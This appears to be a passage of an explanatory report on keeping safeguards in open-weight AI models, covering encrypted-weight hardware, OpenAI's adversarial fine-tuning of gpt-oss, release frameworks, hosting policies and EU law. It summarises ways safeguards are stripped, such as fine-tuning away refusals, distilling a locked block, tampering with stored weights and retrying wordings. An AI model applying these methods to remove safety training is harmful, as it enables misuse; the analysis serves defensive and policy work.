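A more serious problem is that the makers of these chips don't claim to stop physical attacks, as Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) point out in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, their draft standard for protecting models against the most capable states. A cloud company can post guards around a data centre, but an adversary who owns the machine can work on it undisturbed for months. Thiergart and colleagues add that the B200's generation of chips relies on a separate processor's protected environment to keep its memory isolated, so a flaw in that processor could expose the model too.

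### Decrypting the weights a little at a time

Some researchers have designed hardware to protect against an adversary who owns the device. *TESSERA* (Naskar, 2026) considers phones and other small machines in which the main processor and the AI chip share one memory. On one such device, Naskar recovered every weight of three small models exactly, with only administrator access. Encrypting the file on disk isn't enough if the weights then sit unencrypted in shared memory.

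In Tessera, the weights stay encrypted in the shared memory. A small circuit decrypts them 64 bytes at a time on their way into the AI chip's private memory. It does so by combining the stored bits with a secret sequence called a keystream. Wherever two bits differ the result is 1, and wherever they match it is 0:

weights 1011 combined with keystream 0110 gives stored bits 1101

stored bits 1101 combined with keystream 0110 gives weights 1011

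The circuit computes the keystream from a secret key and the block's memory address, so it can start before the block arrives. On the three processors Naskar tested, computing the keystream took 4 to 17 nanoseconds and fetching data from memory took 39 to 72, so the keystream would normally be ready in time.

Using the address also prevents a leak by giving each block a different keystream. If two blocks shared a keystream, anyone could cancel it out by combining the blocks' stored bits. Many models contain blocks that are all zeros, and combining one of these with another block would reveal the other block's weights.

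Naskar projects that a chip with this circuit would keep 98.4% of its maximum memory speed. Nobody has built one. The projection combines timings from ordinary processors with calculations, and Naskar calls it an upper limit. The design assumes that the adversary can't open the chip, disrupt its operation or learn the key from its power use.

Tessera hides the weights but doesn't yet stop anyone from changing them. Flipping a stored bit flips the same bit of the decrypted weight, so an adversary with physical access to the memory could alter weights they can't read. Such changes would be more likely to damage the model than to remove only its refusals. Still, a safeguard inside the weights is only secure if the device detects tampering, and Naskar calls the lack of detection the most important gap to close before anyone uses the design. The proposed fix is to store with each block a short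 code that only the holder of a second secret key could compute.

### Putting the key in the chip

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLA*, publish all the weights unencrypted, but in a form that gives useful answers only on a chip that contains a secret key. One block of the model works correctly only if some of its internal values arrive in a shuffled order, and a circuit in the chip shuffles them correctly. The idea resembles the permutation keys of Tiered Language Models, except that the user never sees the key and so can't pass it on. The lock also disables the whole model rather than a single ability.

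The designers shuffle the values that matter most to the model's output, in groups of 16. An adversary could easily undo this shuffling alone by finding the few most important values and trying every order for them. The designers therefore also apply a change that keeps the model's function the same but spreads the importance evenly, so nearly all of the key has to be right. A 7,168-bit key adds less than 0.1% to the computation.

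The researchers tested the lock on four models with 4 billion or 8 billion weights. Without the right key, the models were useless. Attacks that searched for the key for up to two hours returned at most 86% of the values to their places when the lock covered 256 values, and at most 38% when it covered 8,192. But the researchers ran these tests on an ordinary workstation, and the chip is still a design.

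Li and colleagues concede that an adversary with enough computing power could use distillation to replace the locked block. The adversary already has every other block, so this might take far less effort than copying the whole model. The design also assumes that the chip runs only models its owner has authorised. Otherwise, a licensed user could fine-tune the refusals out of the other blocks and run the altered model on the same chip with the lock still in place.

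### A sealed device for the weights

The most ambitious proposal is a secure weight module, a device that would store a model's weights and do all its calculations inside a tamper-resistant case. It would accept requests and return answers but have no command for reading the weights. Gekker and colleagues argue that today's protected environments depend on dozens of components, any of which could expose the weights if compromised. A secure weight module would have no operating system and could perform only a few fixed operations, so engineers might be able to prove important facts about its security.

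They suggest aiming for a slowdown of less than 10%, but nobody has built such a device, and they think it is probably several years from being ready. They report that leading firms estimate it would take 18 months to four years to develop tamper resistance against states. The plan also calls for putting the equivalent of a full AI chip inside the case, whereas existing sealed modules for cryptographic keys contain much simpler circuits.

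### One broken device

Anyone who extracts the weights from an approved device can publish them, and the release then becomes an ordinary open-weight one. The developer can't undo this, just as it can't undo the leak of a permutation key. In Tessera, every device receives the same key for a given model. Giving each device its own key wouldn't help much, since every key would unlock the same weights.

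The risk grows with the number of devices. Suppose a developer approves 10,000 devices, and each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being compromised. The chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. A real adversary would also pick the weakest kind of device and keep trying.

Thieves can steal a hosted model's weights too, but the developer has only a few sites to defend. A developer could get some of the same benefit by approving devices only for a few organisations it has vetted. Even a device that attackers eventually break may be worth having. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, so a device that withstood attack for two years might protect a model for about as long as its abilities were unusual.

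Hardware protections don't stop users from wording requests to get past a refusal. The developer of a hosted model can notice someone making hundreds of attempts and close their account, but on a private device, a user can try as many wordings as they like without anyone knowing. So although encrypted local weights are much harder to tamper with than open weights, they may be easier to misuse in this way than a hosted model.

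The developer could respond to a safety flaw by sending out corrected weights. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* estimates that a minor update, such as a safety patch, changes 2% to 5% of a model's weights, so sending only the differences would cut the download by 95% to 98%. But to make sure people install the update, the developer would need keys that expire, and those keys would also let it switch the model off.

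### What users give up

A model that runs only on approved hardware is not an open-weight model in the usual sense, even if anyone can download the encrypted file. Its users can't do most of the things that people want open weights for:

| | Requests stay private | Works offline | Users can inspect the weights | Users can fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary open weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
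| Hosted model | Only if the provider keeps them private | No | No | Only through the provider |
| Split model, some layers on a server | Partly | No | Only the published layers | Only the published layers |
| Encrypted weights in approved hardware | Yes | If the device may keep its key | No | Only if the approved software allows it |

Fine-tuning is the hardest of these to restore. Approved software could let people fine-tune a model inside the protected environment without seeing the weights. But someone could use it to remove the model's refusals, as researchers have done through companies' fine-tuning services. The software would have to check the training data, but even harmless data can weaken refusals.

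For some organisations, losing these freedoms wouldn't matter much. *From Overloaded to Guaranteed* (2026) describes a mid-sized hospital whose own server would handle about 648,000 requests a day for tasks such as sorting patients by urgency and writing up records. The hospital runs the model itself mainly to keep patients' data on its own machines and to save money. An encrypted model in a protected environment would also keep the data there, and might be more capable than any open-weight model the hospital could get. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) argues that an open release does little for users who can neither examine a model nor benefit from changing it, and points out that knowing the weights helps attackers.

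Others would lose a lot. *MITRA* (2026) describes a physics collaboration that runs a compressed open-weight model on graphics cards with 15 gigabytes of memory, so that unpublished results never leave its network. With an encrypted model, the collaboration could have the same privacy only if the developer had approved those cards and allowed that compression. It would also need the developer to stay in business and keep issuing keys.

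Researchers who study models have the strongest objection to approved hardware. *OLMo* (2024), which introduced a model released with its training data, argues that openness is essential for understanding what language models can do and for letting more people help develop them. It accepts that someone may use the model to cause harm, but argues that openness also speeds up research into preventing harm. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek's R1, whose release let outside researchers do safety work on a model close to the leading ones. Approved hardware would block much of that work. Qi and colleagues could show that TAR was weaker than its designers had reported because they could fine-tune the model however they liked, which a sealed device is meant to prevent.

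The value of releasing an encrypted model depends largely on what the developer would do otherwise. If the developer would only have offered the model from its own servers, an encrypted version gives people privacy and perhaps offline use. If it would have published the weights, encrypting them stops everyone from inspecting the model, modifying it or using it independently of the developer, in order to restrict a few people. That could be worthwhile for a model with a dangerous ability that the developer can't leave out, such as advanced hacking, but it is hard to justify for a model whose misuse would add little to what people can already do.

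## How are release decisions made when safeguards can be removed?

A developer that expects someone to remove a model's refusals can't count them as protection when deciding whether to release it. The developer has to assess the model's absolute risk, which is what an adversary could do with it after tampering. It also has to consider the release's marginal risk, which is how much more an adversary could do with the tampered model than with what is already available.

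Suppose a test of dangerous ability runs from 0 to 100, and the developer thinks serious danger starts at 80. The new model scores 5 as released, because it refuses most of the questions, and 60 after tampering. The best open model already available scores 57 after the same tampering. The 5 is irrelevant to the decision because an adversary can remove the refusals. The 60 is well below 80, and it is 3 points higher than what an adversary can already get.

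Developers have often estimated a model's possible harm from how often the released version refuses unsafe prompts. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the reports on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 did this.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to know whether an adversary could fine-tune the model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry, or in hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. A model counts as High in biology if it gives novices enough real help to create a known biological threat.

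The researchers assumed a much richer attacker than designers of tamper-resistant safeguards usually do. This attacker has technical expertise, can collect specialised data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but can't train a comparable model from scratch. The researchers used OpenAI's own tools for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward.

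OpenAI's researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it scored about as well as before on a test of difficult science questions. So by OpenAI's own evidence, premise 4 also held for gpt-oss's refusals.

For biology, they also trained the model to search the web while it reasoned. The training data included questions from the WMDP test and laboratory protocols in which gpt-oss had to find errors that another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted. One test asked for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model refused to answer, so it scored 0. The altered model beat the experts' score of about 20%, but it still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in protocols. Most of the improvement came from removing the refusals and adding the web browser, which suggests that the extra training taught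 the model comparatively little biology.

OpenAI had already judged o3, a closed model, to be below High. The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than a version of o3 without refusals on one of the four biology tests and lower on the other three. On a further set of tests from SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with a web browser.

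Wallace and colleagues tried to improve the model's hacking by training it on 264 puzzles, but its score on professional-level puzzles barely changed. Neither it nor o3 could break through any of five simulated networks without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals couldn't raise its score. Most of its failures were general ones, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach. The researchers estimate that with 367 attempts at each puzzle, the model would solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on somebody else's network probably couldn't.

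OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the model had not reached High in either field. The company also found that another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests, and it published the weights.

This is much better evidence than a refusal rate, because few adversaries have tools as good as OpenAI's. The comparison with other open models was also cautious, because the researchers did not fine-tune those models. They therefore probably underestimated what an adversary could already get and overestimated what gpt-oss would add.

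The absolute result is less certain because the researchers gave the model only simple tools, had no examples of newly discovered software flaws to train it on, and did not try restoring the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out before pretraining. They found that halving several biology datasets made no noticeable difference to the model, so they suggest an adversary might gain little by restoring the filtered documents. But a model trained on half of a dataset still learns a good deal from it, so this is weak evidence about text the model has never seen.

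### A baseline that rises with every release

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI measured its model against "a moving target", using its own framework and without outside oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba published similarly capable models within weeks, without presenting comparable tests.

Small increases in risk can add up, as Bengio and colleagues warned. In the example with scores out of 100, suppose every developer may publish a model that scores up to 3 points above the best open one. If the best score starts at 57, the eighth release can take it to 81, past the point where serious danger starts, even though every release followed the rule. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning themselves and say developers should also consider absolute risk. They expect that even small open models may reach High if progress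 continues at a similar pace.

The objection applies to a later model that passes only the marginal test, not to gpt-oss, which OpenAI says passed both. However, an absolute limit does little good unless it binds all the leading developers. Once somebody has published a model that scores 81, another developer protects almost nobody by withholding an equally capable one. This is why Özcan and colleagues want shared standards in place of each company's judgement.

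### How long does withholding a model help?

Keeping a model closed gives protection only until someone publishes an open model that is about as capable. The Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it and found that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), its overall capabilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its hacking ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

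CAISI, which is part of the standards agency NIST, also tested how well GLM-5.2 resisted jailbreaks, but only by varying the prompts. NIST (2026) notes that even when a model does well on such tests, people running it on their own machines can still get round its safeguards.

GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, may have narrowed the gap in hacking further. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* describes a test in which Anthropic asked models to write working attacks on Google's Chrome browser. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had not released to the public, in 56. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. On a harder test of attacks that take full control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos 6%. After Anthropic removed GLM-5.3's refusals, the model refused only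 6% of harmful requests.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has called for regulation, so it has an interest in this result. But CAISI reportedly reached a similar conclusion about GLM-5.3 in September. Two other popular open models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 0% on the harder test. The gap between open and closed models therefore depends a lot on which open model and which ability is measured, so an average can hide a dangerous exception.

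A delay of a few months may still be useful. Anthropic gave software developers access to a Mythos-class model so that they could find and fix flaws before such models became widely available. Defences against a pathogen usually take longer to build than a software update, so a delay of the same length would probably achieve less in biology.

Developers sometimes argue that withholding a model is pointless because a competitor will soon publish a similar one. This is partly circular, since similar models appear quickly because companies keep publishing them. The argument is reasonable for the developer of the third-best open model but much weaker for a developer about to publish the best one, because that release sets the baseline for everyone else.

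### Staged release and access by tier

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 for two weeks before publishing its weights. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the weights of their most capable hacking models, and they require organisations to register before using them. A staged release gives defenders a head start, but afterwards anyone can download the same model. Defenders can find some flaws in widely used software in two weeks, but that may not be long enough for most people to install the fixes.

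Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose permanent tiers:

| Tier | Purpose | Who gets access | Public weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Education and training | Anyone, even anonymously | Yes |
| Exploration | Research and development | Identified users, with stricter checks for more capable systems | Sometimes |
| Frontier | The most capable and consequential work | Vetted organisations | No |

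An independent body would score each system on its capability, its autonomy, the seriousness of the field it works in, and its use and safety record. The system would fall in the highest tier that any score indicates. So a system that acts unsupervised for long periods couldn't qualify for the learning tier just because its developer called it a teaching aid.

Toh and Jain argue for keeping frontier weights private mainly because a safety test covers only the version tested. People can turn a model that passed into many versions that wouldn't, and nobody has to test those versions before using them. This argument fits the evidence on refusals. But the proposal amounts to not publishing the most capable models, and it would fail if a developer in a country outside the scheme published one.

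### Hosting sites and licences

After weights are made public, the sites that distribute them still have some control. Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in early October 2026 the site took down an altered version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. The same user's other altered models stayed up, including another version of GLM-5.3, as did models that other people marketed for attacks. The company didn't answer questions about why it had removed only that one.

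The policy is hard to enforce partly because it depends on what a model is designed for. An uploader can give a model a neutral name and description without making it any less useful to an attacker. A ban on every model without refusals would be simpler to enforce, but it would also affect people who use such models to test their own defences.

The site has also had trouble enforcing clearer rules, such as its ban on sexual images made without the subject's consent. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, found that only 3% of the hosted applications it audited moderated their outputs at all, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*.

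Stricter enforcement would mostly stop casual misusers. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards anyway, but offering altered models to everyone is a different matter.

Licences can forbid particular uses, but many don't. GLM-5.2 was released under the MIT licence, which allows unrestricted commercial use and requires no registration, according to Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack*. When a licence does restrict use, people who upload altered versions of the model often don't carry the restrictions over. An anonymous attacker also has very little reason to obey a licence, unlike a company with assets and a reputation to lose.

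### Safeguards at other points

Some defences work the same way whichever model an adversary has. Someone who wants to build a virus may need to order custom DNA from a company. The company can compare the order with the sequences of known pathogens and refuse to fill it if they match. Özcan and colleagues recommend screening orders more rigorously.

Removing a model's refusals doesn't bypass the screening of DNA orders. But screening helps only against attacks that need ordered DNA, and an adversary will look for a supplier that doesn't screen. Hacking has no comparable step that most attacks require, so defenders rely largely on fixing software faster than attackers can exploit it.

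### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), the Act's code of practice requires the developer of a model with systemic risk, even if it is openly licensed, to evaluate it, test it adversarially, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

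The rules have less effect on whoever alters the model afterwards. That person takes on a developer's duties only if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that this leaves a gap, because the European Commission's guidelines exclude minor modifications and removing refusals takes very little computing.

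A rough calculation supports the point about computing. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token. The 10,000-step attack on the Deep Ignorance models, which had 6.9 billion weights, used 305 million tokens, so it took

6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations

or about 1/800,000 of the Act's threshold. Most removals of refusals take far less than that. A regulator could still argue that stripping out the refusals significantly changes a model's systemic risk, however little computing it took. Gomes adds that a company which builds a product on an altered model may be liable for harm under the EU's product liability rules. Neither would do much about someone who uploads an altered model anonymously.

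### The dispute over restricting open weights

In 2024 a US government agency concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government build up its ability to monitor them. Straight Arrow News reported that by the summer of 2026 both the US and China were considering new restrictions.

That July, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, published a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. CBS News reported that the companies acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that open models make it easier to discover and fix vulnerabilities. They said defenders need models of comparable ability because attackers already use advanced AI. Anthropic did not sign, and days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, writing that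 the opposite seemed "at least as likely".

Both sides have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Both also have evidence from 2026. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack on its servers is the sort of case the letter describes, while GLM-5.3's attacks on Chrome support Amodei's worry. The two sides disagree mainly about whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same model. The answer may differ by subject, because a defender who finds a software flaw first can fix it, but one who learns how to make a pathogen more dangerous still has to develop a vaccine.

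Gomes opposes restrictions for a different reason. He argues that they don't address the underlying weakness, which is that fine-tuning removes safeguards from closed models too. In earlier work, Qi and colleagues removed the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples through the company's own service, for less than $0.20. But OpenAI hosts the altered model, so it still controls it and can withdraw it.

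His argument about displacement is stronger. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the chips that AI models run on. If people elsewhere lose access to open weights, Gomes expects them to turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers and unofficial channels, where oversight is weaker. His evidence comes from export controls on chips and from employees who use prohibited chatbots at work, so it doesn't show how people would react to limits on publishing weights. He would rather let weights circulate and put controls in the chips that run them. That would add the cost of approved hardware and leave chips already in use uncontrolled.

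Tse and colleagues published their framework in November 2026. It comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety, and Z.ai itself, and it neither rejects open release nor treats it as the default. Developers would simulate tampering before release, compare the result with existing models, and place the model in one of three zones:

- green, where even altered versions pose an acceptable risk and the developer can publish the weights
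- yellow, where the developer restricts access or releases the model in stages
- red, where the developer suspends the release

The framework sets lower limits for open models than for closed ones, because a closed model's operator can still step in after release. The limits can also depend on how well society can cope, so a model that would be unacceptable today might be acceptable if DNA screening were thorough. This seems right in principle, but the framework gives no formula for weighing these factors and calls for "holistic judgment", so two careful developers could put the same model in different zones. It presents GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, although one of the two organisations that wrote the framework also made that model and decided when to publish it.

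If a model is found to belong in the red zone after its weights are public, the only step the framework offers is to refer the problem to hosting sites, other companies and governments.
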